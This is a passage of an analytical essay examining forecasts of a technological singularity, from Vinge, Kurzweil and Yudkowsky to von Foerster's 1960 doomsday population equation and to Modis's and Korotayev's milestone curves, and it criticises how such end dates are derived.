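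Two minorities at the workshop disagreed about how much computing power the brain has. One thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of it. The other suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gain takes 15 years and a ten-billionfold gain takes 50, so computers would match the brain in 2007 by the first estimate and in 2042 by the second. As long as the exponential growth continues, a ten-million-fold difference between estimates of the brain's power moves the forecast by only 35 years.

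Vinge thought that if the larger figure was right, hardware improvement would probably level off early in the 2000s, because chip design would become too complex for people to handle and too hard to automate. The world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever become conscious. He said people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

In a later talk, Vinge (2005) offered a half-joking law that would also prevent the runaway. Under this law, the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power, so each doubling of that power adds the same fixed amount. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear improvement in software. He listed some symptoms to watch for, such as large software projects failing and demand for hardware falling behind supply. By then he described the singularity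 as "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future if there was no catastrophe.

So the curve became a way to guess when a threshold would be crossed, and the singularity's date became the date of that event. A slump in productivity no longer counts against a coming singularity unless it also slows work on intelligent machines, and the long record of accelerating change, which Adams and the demographers had treated as the evidence, is now only weak evidence for one.

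In Vinge's account, progress becomes much faster at the singularity, so the acceleration does not end there. The singularity instead ends the period in which people do the inventing and can follow what happens. If the rate of change peaks, it does so later, when the machines reach physical limits. Neither Good nor Vinge tried to date that peak.

The singularity may also be hard to date as an event. Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than a hundred hours and come without obvious warning, from a soft one that lasts years. He said people might argue about exactly when a soft takeoff began and ended. People who think the singularity has already begun are in effect claiming to be inside a soft takeoff. Vinge also pointed out that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regular property fails, and nothing there has to become infinite. That removes the common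 objection that something would have to become infinite, but an infinity was also the one feature that would have made the moment unmistakable.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil made accelerating progress central to the singularity again. He set out what he called the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), expanded it in a 2001 essay, and based *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) on it. The law's premise is that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress accelerates.

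Kurzweil argued that any single technology follows an S-curve. As one method nears its limit, the pressure to replace it grows, and another method takes over on a new S-curve. His main example was computing, which had passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, covers only the last of these. The price of a calculation had been falling since about 1900, well before chips existed.

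This answers the objection that growth will stop when chips reach a limit, but a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only under particular conditions. Suppose each new method replaces the last after ten years and has a ceiling a hundred times higher. The chain then grows a hundredfold every decade. If each interval between replacements is instead half as long as the one before, the chain runs to infinity at a finite date. If each ceiling is only slightly higher than the last, or if no successor turns up, the chain flattens into one large S-curve. Feedback makes a successor more likely but can't guarantee one, so the law is a generalisation from the replacements that have already happened.

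Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, the same doubling time Adams had claimed for coal power. From this he concluded that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Applying the rate at the end of each decade, which rises from 2 to 1,024 times the starting rate, gives 20,460 years, while applying the rate at the start of each decade gives half that. He also thought that the growth rate of computing was itself rising. Even then the curve need not reach infinity, because growth can be faster than exponential and still be finite at every date.

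He therefore had to take thresholds from outside his curves, and he chose two. The first was human-level artificial intelligence, which he expected in 2029 and defined by the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. The second was the singularity, which he expected in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, so all human brains, taken as ten billion, perform about 10^26. He projected that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy that much computing. At that price, spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains each year.

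On Kurzweil's figures, 2045 is the year when machine intelligence will have become overwhelming, at a billion times human capacity. Nothing special happens to the curve at that threshold. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward about ten years, and a threshold of a trillion would delay it about ten years, so the date is more precise than the idea behind it. Human-level machines arrive 16 years before 2045 on the same smooth curve and do not visibly bend it, although their arrival was the central event for Good and Vinge.

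Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates, 2029 and 2045. Many other forecasters moved their dates in the nineteen years between the two books, some by decades, so he has at least stood by a prediction that can fail. The 2029 prediction will be easier to check than the 2045 one, since people can largely agree on what a machine must do to meet it. For 2045 he expects people to have merged with artificial intelligence and multiplied their intelligence many times over.

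### Three schools that contradict one another

By the mid-2000s, people were conflating these ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on artificial intelligence, tried to separate them again by sorting them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
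| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the future after that point | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman machines to describe the year 2099. The forecaster is predicting the behaviour of minds that the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. He also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take charge of it, which the intelligence-explosion school denies. Kurzweil's forecast of 16 years between human-level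 machines and the singularity fits this description.

The other two schools also conflict. One predicts that superhuman intelligence will surge until it hits physical limits, while the strong event-horizon claim holds that superhuman minds are "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky illustrated the event-horizon claim with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, a person would have to play as well as it did. But a weak player who couldn't predict its moves could still predict that it would beat him. Some facts about a superior mind are easier to foresee than others, so "absolutely unpredictable" is too strong. Vinge didn't keep to the claim either. His 1993 paper goes on to suggest that superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves.

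The strong form of the intelligence explosion depends on the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers fewer than one more on average and grows if each triggers more than one. If the average is 0.95, a single improvement produces 20 in total, including itself. At 1.05, the sequence grows until something outside stops it. No one in 2007 had measured this average for machine intelligence, and it could be above one for a while and then fall as the easy improvements run out.

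Yudkowsky's three schools overlap. Vinge's 1993 paper belongs to all of them, because it takes its date from a hardware trend, its mechanism from Good, and its conclusion from the idea that the future becomes unpredictable. Ordinary usage has stayed mixed too. LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky founded, lists all three meanings, gives 2045 as Kurzweil's date, and mostly uses the word for the intelligence explosion.

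Yudkowsky also mentioned a definition that he did not count as a school. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of Californian technology enthusiasts, had defined the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. He objected, correctly, that this is only a definition, with no supporting argument or stated consequences. But it is the only one of these meanings that directly includes an end to the acceleration. The three schools describe what might drive change or hide its results, and even taken together, their core claims do not establish when change would stop getting faster.

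### Characters who cannot agree on the date

One option for novelists was to leave out the future that Vinge said they could not describe. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the characters in Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skip the crucial period in suspended time, and the book only implies that a singularity took place while they were away.

The British writer Charles Stross instead depicted the transition itself. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family across the 21st century as people copy their minds into computers and start taking the planets apart for raw material. In the fifth chapter, set in the 2040s, copies of about sixty human minds are travelling to a brown dwarf, an object too small to burn like a star, in a computer the size of a drink can. A journalist on board asks some of them whether they believe in the singularity and, if so, when it happened.

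Pierre, one of the crew, says the singularity happened four years ago, when they started running as software on the ship. Su Ang puts it "back in the teens", when the first uploaded minds, which belonged to lobsters, won their freedom. Boris replies that it hasn't happened yet, because a singularity means an infinite rate of change. Pierre then changes his answer to 11 a.m. on 6 June 1969, when, he says, one computer sent another the first packets over what became the internet. He argues that nobody before then could have predicted the world that followed. (The first message between two sites on the real network was sent on 29 October that year.) Boris ends by calling the idea a Christian rapture recycled for atheists.

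The characters in *Accelerando* agree on the history but disagree about what counts as a singularity. Boris wants the infinity in the formula, while Ang is looking for a fundamental change in the human condition. Pierre's test for 1969 is unpredictability, but many other events would pass it. Few people in 1450, for example, could have foreseen the effects of printing. In his 2005 talk, Vinge cited *Accelerando* as an example of a soft takeoff, whose beginning and end are open to debate.

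Stross also has the acceleration pause. In the same chapter, the solar system's computing power per gram has stopped rising and will not rise much further until someone dismantles the larger planets. In the table of contents, "Point of Inflexion" comes between "Slow Takeoff" and "Singularity". Growth on an S-curve begins to slow at the inflection point, but the most violent changes in Stross's book come after it.

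Twenty years on, Stross described the book as a record of his own state of mind. According to AFP's *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross’ dark take on Silicon Valley ‘religion’*, he had been an overworked programmer at a start-up during the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, close to a nervous breakdown from "dealing with an exponential growth curve", and was trying to capture the "future shock" he was living with. His remark helps to explain why the acceleration feels so convincing in the novel. It also helps to explain why a vivid sense of acceleration is poor evidence about technology as a whole, since the growth he experienced was that of one young company in a boom.

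In *2312* (2012), by the American novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, the "Accelerando" runs from 2160 to 2220, when people apply a stock of new technologies all at once and spread through the solar system. They hollow out asteroids and fill them with landscapes, work described in a handbook in the novel as "the heart of the Accelerando". Robinson's readers live in the "Dithering", which Worlds Without End dates from 2005 to 2060, a time when people could see a crisis coming and failed to prevent it.

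The slowing that follows, the "Ritard", lasts from 2220 to 2270. Historians in the novel debate its causes, but they point to the completed settlement of Mars, the shortage of good unclaimed asteroids, and the depletion of the most accessible resources. The expansion runs out of room, as on von Neumann's finite earth but on a larger scale. Strange Horizons treats Robinson's "Accelerando" as another name for the singularity, but superhuman minds do not end the acceleration. Libarynth's *2312*, a set of reading notes, quotes a passage in which people have become augmented and very long-lived without becoming any wiser or more intelligent.

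Charlotte Shortback, the historian who names these periods, does so only in the last years of the 23rd century, about seventy years after the slowing began. She likes to tell a story against herself, in which she proposed in a talk that the past thousand years be called the late feudal period, and a man asked her afterwards what made her think it was late.

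## The case for an end ahead, calculated from growth curves

Several scientists have tried to calculate when the acceleration will end by fitting a hyperbola to past growth and finding the date at which the curve reaches infinity. They argue that world population followed such a curve closely for centuries, and that a plausible mechanism would make it do so. The mechanism matters because many formulas can fit a rising line, and one with a cause behind it is more likely to keep fitting.

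### More people, more ideas

Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. As numbers rise in a fixed space, each animal gets less food, so births fall or deaths rise, and the population levels off along an S-curve, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that human population growth might instead speed up as numbers rise, because people can talk to one another. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and borrowed their reasoning from game theory. Animals that can't communicate compete with each other for food, whereas people can form coalitions, until the whole species acts as a single player in a game against nature. If a larger coalition plays better, each extra person makes survival easier for the rest.

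In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, described earlier, invention drives growth instead of coalitions. More people have more ideas, and those ideas let the land feed more people, so the growth rate rises with the population, which produces a hyperbola.

In Kremer's model, population and technology can together produce an infinity that neither could produce alone. A fixed number of inventors would improve technology at a steady percentage rate, which is only exponential growth. A growing population with fixed technology would run out of food. Kendiukhov (2020) points out this feature of the model in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*.

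Kremer also had some evidence from outside the growth curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. As his model predicts, the larger regions, which had presumably started with more people, had denser populations and more advanced technology by 1500. But there are only a few such regions, and they differed in crops, animals and climate as well as in size.

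### Twenty-four estimates and an equation

Von Foerster and his colleagues tested their idea on 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958. They threw out estimates that seemed to be copies of others. They did not assume that the growth rate rises in exact proportion to population, but let it rise with some power of N, and asked the data for the power. That gave three unknown numbers, which they fitted by least squares, the method that makes the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

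population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates differed from this curve by about 7% on average. Most impressively, the fitted exponent was 0.990 ± 0.009, close to the value of exactly 1 that the simplest version of the feedback requires.

The paper prints the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, although its own general formula gives 0.50. The fitted end date, 2026.87, falls in the middle of November, but the error was five and a half years either way, so the fit could not identify a specific day such as Friday, 13 November. The New York Times reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked near the middle of the range for a suitable day and found a Friday the 13th, according to an article in *Science* excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The day was also his birthday, as he was born in Vienna on 13 November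 1911.

Von Foerster and colleagues were more serious about the year. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they put their own error at about ten years. If the successive forecasts really do converge on one date, that supports the curve, since a curve of the wrong shape would tend to give a date that drifts. But the errors shrank mainly because the date was getting closer. As a share of the time remaining, they fell only from about a quarter of the twelve centuries ahead of Charlemagne to about a seventh of the 67 years left in 1960.

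They also ran the equation backwards. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it also gives a single person about 200 billion years ago, when astronomers then thought the universe was only about 24 billion years old. They acknowledged that the equation doesn't hold that far back, because its assumption that people communicate loses its meaning.

The table compares the equation's results with present-day figures for world population. Most of the figures up to 1974 come from WATTBA's *Doomsday* (2026), which takes them from the United Nations and the website Our World in Data. The last figure comes from DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

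| Year | Equation | Present-day figure |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.13 billion | about 0.25 billion |
| 1500 | 0.36 billion | about 0.5 billion |
| 1800 | 0.83 billion | about 1 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion (start of year) | about 8.3 billion |

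The equation held up well for about thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to falter only around 1993, halfway between its publication and its predicted doomsday. Few forecasts last that long, and this one used no information on contraception, medicine or farming.

A plain exponential forecast did better, though. Population took 47 years to double from two billion in 1927 to four billion in 1974. Anyone who assumed in 1974 that the next doubling would also take 47 years would have forecast eight billion for 2021. The United Nations put the actual date at 15 November 2022. The hyperbolic equation gives 45 billion for that date. Until about 1990, the two curves were too close together to tell from the population record which fit better.

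### The date passes

The first objections came from demographers, who resented the intrusion. They pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, but the equation's doubling time stays above nine months until the middle of 2025, so the objection is weak for the decades before then. Two years after publication, the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The forecast did fail, but it took longer than he predicted.

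When the date arrived last month, most of the coverage treated it as a joke or a failed prophecy. In a commentary marking the anniversary in *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall drew a lesson about the "dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Shendruk set the date among some 280 dated doomsdays and argued that such dates reflect what people feared when they made them, which in 1960 was crowding. In *News just in*, Hart (2026), a mathematician whom the BBC had asked about the end of the world, congratulated humanity on having slowed to "merely exponential growth".

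The error margin of five and a half years allows an end date as late as the spring of 2032. But even if only the date is changed to that, the equation still gives about 33 billion people today, four times the real number.

A few people thought the coverage had missed the point. Rocha (2026), who knew von Foerster and had discussed the doomsday paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that it was tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. According to Rocha, he wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can react to its own condition, and to persuade people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

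Rocha is recalling old conversations with a man who had helped his career, but the paper supports his account in places. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Its last part proposes a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold population steady the way a thermostat holds temperature. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children. Hart's figures show that the birth rate has since fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people a year, and the number of children per woman from five to 2.2, without any such mechanism.

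The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Von Foerster's equation has no term for that choice, but the last page of the paper discusses it.

Still, the paper can't be only a warning. It also says, with no sign of joking, that doomsday can be predicted to within about ten years and that technology will keep people fed for at least three more generations. Readers in 1960 took it at face value. Time magazine reported that von Foerster foretold extinction "with earnest and scholarly equations", rather than as a mystic would. Most likely, he believed the curve described the past, thought it showed real danger, and did not expect anyone to let it run to the end.

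### New data, later dates

Population growth had peaked around 1963, so a later end date required either another measure or a looser fit to the curve. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette used both in 2001. They fitted world population, economic output and stock market indices together, and allowed each series to wobble around the hyperbola, with the wobbles coming faster as the end date approached. They estimated an end date of about 2052, give or take ten years. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the world's total economic output going back to 10,000 BC. He added random shocks to the equation so that it produced a range of possible futures instead of one line, and the median end date was about 2047.

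Using output instead of population requires a different explanation of growth as well as different data, though output may look like a safer choice because people can get richer without having more children. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted hyperbolas to population since the year 1000 and to output since 700. Population followed 1/(T − t), and output followed 1/(T − t)². Each time the years remaining until T halve, population doubles and output quadruples, so income per head doubles too. In the simple version of Kremer's model, income per head never rises because people multiply until they are back at bare subsistence, so that version can't explain why output grew faster than population.

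Bellina and colleagues derive the population curve differently. They take the argument about pairs that Ogburn's combinations of inventions suggested and apply it to people, so that growth depends on the number of possible couples. This isn't a very convincing account of births. A village of 1,000 has a hundred times as many possible couples as one of 100, but each person can still have only so many children, and the curve requires the number of children per person to rise.

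Their figures for invention don't support a hyperbola either. US patents rose very quickly until about 1860, and their growth since 1900 has been exponential. If people's ideas drive the curve, a count of ideas should follow the same pattern. Patents are a poor count because they also depend on laws and fees, but they are the only series in the study that comes close to measuring ideas.

Heylighen argues in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that more efficient technology makes further innovation easier, because people can develop, test and pass on new ideas with less effort and have more time left for research. His argument does not depend on population size. One of his examples is the speed of sending information. A letter carried on horseback for a month conveyed 0.03 bits a second, and a 19th-century telegraph conveyed 3. The first links between computers in the 1960s carried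 300, and optical cables were carrying billions when he wrote. The first hundredfold gain after the telegraph took about a century, and the next several-million-fold gain took about forty years.

This acceleration is real, but only in the best available method of doing one thing. Over the same period, the time needed to travel around the world fell from more than two years for Magellan's ships to less than a day, and has stayed there. Heylighen extrapolates to a singularity around 2040, which he interprets as the web and its users becoming a "global brain". He also says that numbers only partly capture his mostly qualitative trends, so it is hard to know what the 2040 date measures.

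Kendiukhov's date relies even less on historical data. He assumes that people are a hundred times as intelligent as their computers and that computers double in power every 18 months, so computers catch up in ten years. Machines then design machines, taking the role that a growing population of inventors plays in Kremer's model, and exponential growth becomes hyperbolic, reaching infinity after another 2.2 years. Counting from 2020, that gives a date of about 2032. He offers it only as an illustration, and he also works out how it changes under other assumptions. A tenfold error in the gap between people and machines moves the date by less than five years. The relation between a designer's intelligence and the speed of progress matters far more. If progress speeds up in direct proportion to intelligence, the last stage takes 2.2 years. If it speeds up only with the tenth root of intelligence,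 the same formula gives about 22 years, and if only with the logarithm, growth never reaches infinity.

### What a fitted date depends on

The end date of a hyperbola can be calculated from a single doubling. On the curve N = C/(T − t), where C is a constant, the time left after any doubling equals the time that doubling took. So if population doubled in the 127 years between 1800 and 1927, the curve through those two points reaches infinity 127 years after 1927, in 2054. The table gives the end date calculated this way from each doubling since 500, using WATTBA's figures.

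| Doubling | Years | Time taken | End date of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 500 million | 500–1500 | 1,000 years | 2500 |
| 500 million to 1 billion | 1500–1800 | 300 years | 2100 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 1800–1927 | 127 years | 2054 |
| 2 to 4 billion | 1927–1974 | 47 years | 2021 |
| 4 to 8 billion | 1974–2022 | 48 years | 2070 |

A date calculated from two points is crude, and a fit to all the data would vary less. But if one hyperbola described the whole record, every row would give roughly the same year. Instead, the date came steadily closer for fifteen centuries, then moved half a century further away in one step, and it will keep moving away. If population never reaches 16 billion, there will be no further row to calculate.

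The same figures cast doubt on the convergence in the 1960 paper. Its curve puts the world's population in AD 500 at about 126 million, and its data lay within about 7% of the curve on average. Our World in Data now gives about twice that number for 500, and about 40% more than the curve does for 1500. Nobody counted the world's population in either year, so historians estimate it from tax lists, the extent of farmland and a few surviving censuses, and fill the gaps with assumptions about how populations grow. Some of the smoothness in the record may come from those assumptions. The small average error therefore shows that the curve fits the estimates, but not necessarily that it fits the actual population.

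The population curve that von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, then infinitely many times in the next 70 years. Measured in doublings, almost all of the curve lay beyond their data. They observed that they had to extrapolate only 4% past their last data point, or some 70 years on top of 1,958. This made the fit seem secure, but it measures the extrapolation in years, which are the wrong unit for a hyperbola.

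The infinity may come from the mathematics and not from the growth. Bellina and colleagues stress that real systems grow in steps, with whole people and whole generations, while in the hyperbolic model every newborn instantly adds to the growth rate. If the same feedback runs in steps of 25 years, starting from 2.8 billion people in 1960, population reaches about 6 billion in 2010, 11 billion in 2035, 28 billion in 2060 and 139 billion in 2085. Population still becomes impossibly large, but it never becomes infinite, so the calculation no longer gives a particular year for the end.

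### A deadline for the trend

People who fit these curves know that nothing becomes infinite, so they take the date to mark a change of regime, like the temperature at which water boils. Kendiukhov quotes Johansen and Sornette, who call singularities mathematical idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Kendiukhov adds that a formula can be accurate over a limited stretch even if it fails at the end of that stretch.

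This defence of the method is reasonable, and population seems to support it. The two-thousand-year trend broke within a human lifetime of the predicted date. A forecaster who had said in 1900 that the pattern of population growth would change by the early 21st century would have deserved some credit.

The prediction of a change of regime by 2026 was certain to come true as long as the hyperbola was right up to 1960, because any quantity growing along a hyperbola has to leave it before the end date or become infinite. Famine, nuclear war, emigration to other planets or smaller families would all have fulfilled it, and the curve can't be used to predict which would happen. Nor can it be used to predict whether the acceleration will end in a slowdown or in superhuman machines, which is what people who quote these dates mostly want to know.

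A good fit to a curve with a singularity gives the latest date by which the old pattern must have stopped, which an exponential fit can't. But the pattern can stop long before that date. Population growth peaked more than sixty years before von Foerster's date. Johansen and Sornette found a similar gap in their own results. They put the peak at 1970, some eighty years before their singularity, and concluded that the world had already entered the transition.

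## The case for a peak and a slowdown, from lists of milestones

World population is at best an indirect measure of technology. Another way to measure change is to list the major events of evolution and history and see whether the gaps between them shrink. Different analyses of such lists have put a singularity in the late 2020s, a peak of change in the 1990s, and an inflection point in 2106.

### Gaps that shrink

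The method uses how long ago each event on the list happened and how many years passed before the next one. On the list used in most of this debate, the wheel and writing appeared 4,907 years before 2000, and Greek democracy and the Buddha followed 2,470 years later. The steam engine appeared 223 years before 2000, and radio, the car and the aeroplane followed 123 years later. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades, whereas they would all be about the same length if great events came at a steady pace.

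Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, plotted the gaps between milestones against the age of each event, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The gaps in his chart, "Countdown to Singularity", range from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil argued that the line did not depend on his choice of events, and added a chart combining fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. He took the line as evidence that biology and technology form one accelerating process, which he expected intelligent machines to speed up beyond the pace of human thought.

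The American blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with most of the book, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that the line can't be extended, because a logarithmic axis that counts back from the present can't run into the future. Kurzweil (2006) repeated in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the charts show only that change has accelerated in the past. He is right about the axis, but this is a large concession, because a line that can't be extended can't be used to date the singularity, and his forecast of 2045 then has to rest on trends in computing.

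### One gap of 45 years

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compiled the list behind one of Kurzweil's charts, but he drew the opposite conclusion from it. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he pooled 302 events from various timelines, found that they fell into 28 clusters, and treated each cluster as one milestone. Milestone 27, for instance, combines nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA, the Second World War and Sputnik.

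Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, so the change each one brings, its score, is 1 divided by the gap that follows it. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap scores twice as much as one followed by a 100-year gap. Nothing else about a milestone, such as how many people it reached or how much richer it made them, affects its score. The latest milestone, the internet and the human genome, has no score until another one follows.

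Modis fitted two curves to the scores. In one, the change per milestone grows by a constant factor of about 2.1. The other is the bell-shaped curve formed by the yearly gains of an S-curve. The table converts both back into years. The S-curve column assumes that the bell is symmetrical about the latest milestone, where his fit puts its centre.

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Continued acceleration | S-curve |
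|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 316 | 270 | about 245 |
| Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 1777 | 123 | 128 | about 124 |
| Radio, car, aeroplane | 1900 | 50 | 61 | about 68 |
| Nuclear energy, transistor, DNA | 1950 | 45 | 29 | about 45 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | not yet known | 14 | 38 |

The curves differ clearly only from 1950 onwards, so the historical case for the S-curve rests on one gap, which lasted 45 years instead of the 29 expected under continued acceleration. Modis called this argument weak, and it is weaker than he allowed. Kurzweil's chart lists the computer, the personal computer and the World Wide Web as three separate events. If Modis had counted the personal computer as a separate milestone, the 45-year gap would have split in two and the slowdown would have disappeared.

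On the S-curve, change peaked in the mid-1990s, and people born in the 1940s may see three milestones in a lifetime, more than anyone before or after them. Because the curve is symmetrical and starts at the Big Bang, Modis also concluded that the universe will end in roughly 15 billion years, but the date of a milestone such as the internet is weak evidence for that.

Modis calls his accelerating curve exponential, but it grows by a constant factor per milestone, not per year. Each gap between milestones is a little under half the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total, as on a hyperbola. He calculated that on this curve milestones would come every six days by 2022, and that infinite change would follow within a year.

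### Five missing milestones

Continued acceleration would have brought new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve puts the next ones in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) counts none since the internet and concludes that change is at its maximum and about to decline. This is a proper test, because he had published the same dates in 2012, when four of the five for continued acceleration were still in the future. The curve that ran to infinity around 2022 has failed it. A gentler acceleration, with gaps of 45, 35 and then 28 years between milestones, would have passed.

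Modis also judged his own forecast. He took the original milestones mostly from other people's timelines, but for the years since 1995 he simply reports that there have been many small milestones and none comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He mentions artificial intelligence as part of a possible cluster for 2033, along with robotics, nanotechnology, bioengineering and a human mission to Mars.

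The AI advances of 2025 and 2026 should count as milestones by the standard he used in 2012. He argued then that people can recognize a real milestone without waiting for historians, because they saw the importance of the internet while it was still spreading and that of nuclear energy even earlier. AI's importance is at least as obvious now as the internet's was in 1995.

Dating the milestone is harder. If it is dated to 2025, the gap since the internet is 30 years, which is shorter than the previous gap of 45 years and the 38 years on the S-curve, but twice as long as continued acceleration required. If it is dated to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the gap is only 17 years. If it is the average date of a cluster that isn't complete yet, it could still fall in 2033, as Modis predicted. All three choices are defensible, but they lead to different conclusions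 about whether change is speeding up.

Compilers with no stake in the shape of the curve, such as the editors of encyclopaedias and museum timelines, are best placed to choose the milestones, but they will need time. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) ends its count of the world's innovations in 1999, because Wikipedia might not yet cover later ones fully. If a quarter of a century is too short for a fair record, it was too early for Modis to count zero milestones, and it is still too early to count one with confidence.

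### A second list and a date in the 2020s

At about the time Modis was working in Geneva, the physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list in Moscow. Neither knew of the other. Panov's list has 20 "biospheric revolutions", which begin with the origin of life and include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first cities and the information revolution of 1950. He also made the charts easier to read by converting the gaps between revolutions into rates and plotting them against the date. A gap of 100 years, for example, becomes a rate of one revolution per century.

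Korotayev applied this to both lists and looked for the end date that gave the best fit. For Modis's milestones he found

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. Panov's list gave almost the same formula, with 1.886 on top and an end date of 2027. Both describe a hyperbola, and each accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate. The formula amounts to a simple rule of thumb: there was about one milestone per century 200 years before the end date, one per millennium 2,000 years before it, and one per billion years two billion years before it. Korotayev was struck that von Foerster's population curve has the same shape and ends at almost the same time.

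He treats the date as an inflection point, not a year of infinite change. Extended past 1995, his formula gives milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, then several more in the five years after that. Unless historians eventually recognise milestones near the first three dates, the pace of change is already slower than the formula predicts.

Two years later, Korotayev and two co-authors arrived at a much later date, 2106, in *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev 2020), which started from 40,000 BC and dealt only with technology. They too interpret the date as an inflection zone and expect no exceptionally fast growth there. In an expanded version of the study, Grinin and his co-authors argue that technology develops in very long cycles, so its acceleration fluctuates. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* applies this theory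 to the coming century and forecasts a powerful new acceleration after the 2030s, followed by a slowdown in the late 21st and early 22nd centuries. It expects the ageing of the world's population to speed technology up at first and later hold it back.

Under the cycle theory, the quiet years that Modis noticed are a lull, not the start of a long decline. A great milestone in 2033 would fit both theories, but Modis expects a 45-year wait after it, while the cycle theory predicts further advances in rapid succession.

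### How to get the same line with no acceleration

Modis himself raised the most serious objection to his list, which is that people remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones. He admitted that this alone could explain why his milestones crowd together. For example, someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was just as important as the internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either.

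Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that one notable event has happened every year, and that the chance of an event making the list is 2 divided by its age in years. An event from 200 years ago then has a 1 in 100 chance, so the list contains about one event per century from that period. It contains about one per millennium from 2,000 years ago. This is Korotayev's rule of thumb, and here it arises only because older events are more likely to be forgotten, while the rate of events stays constant.

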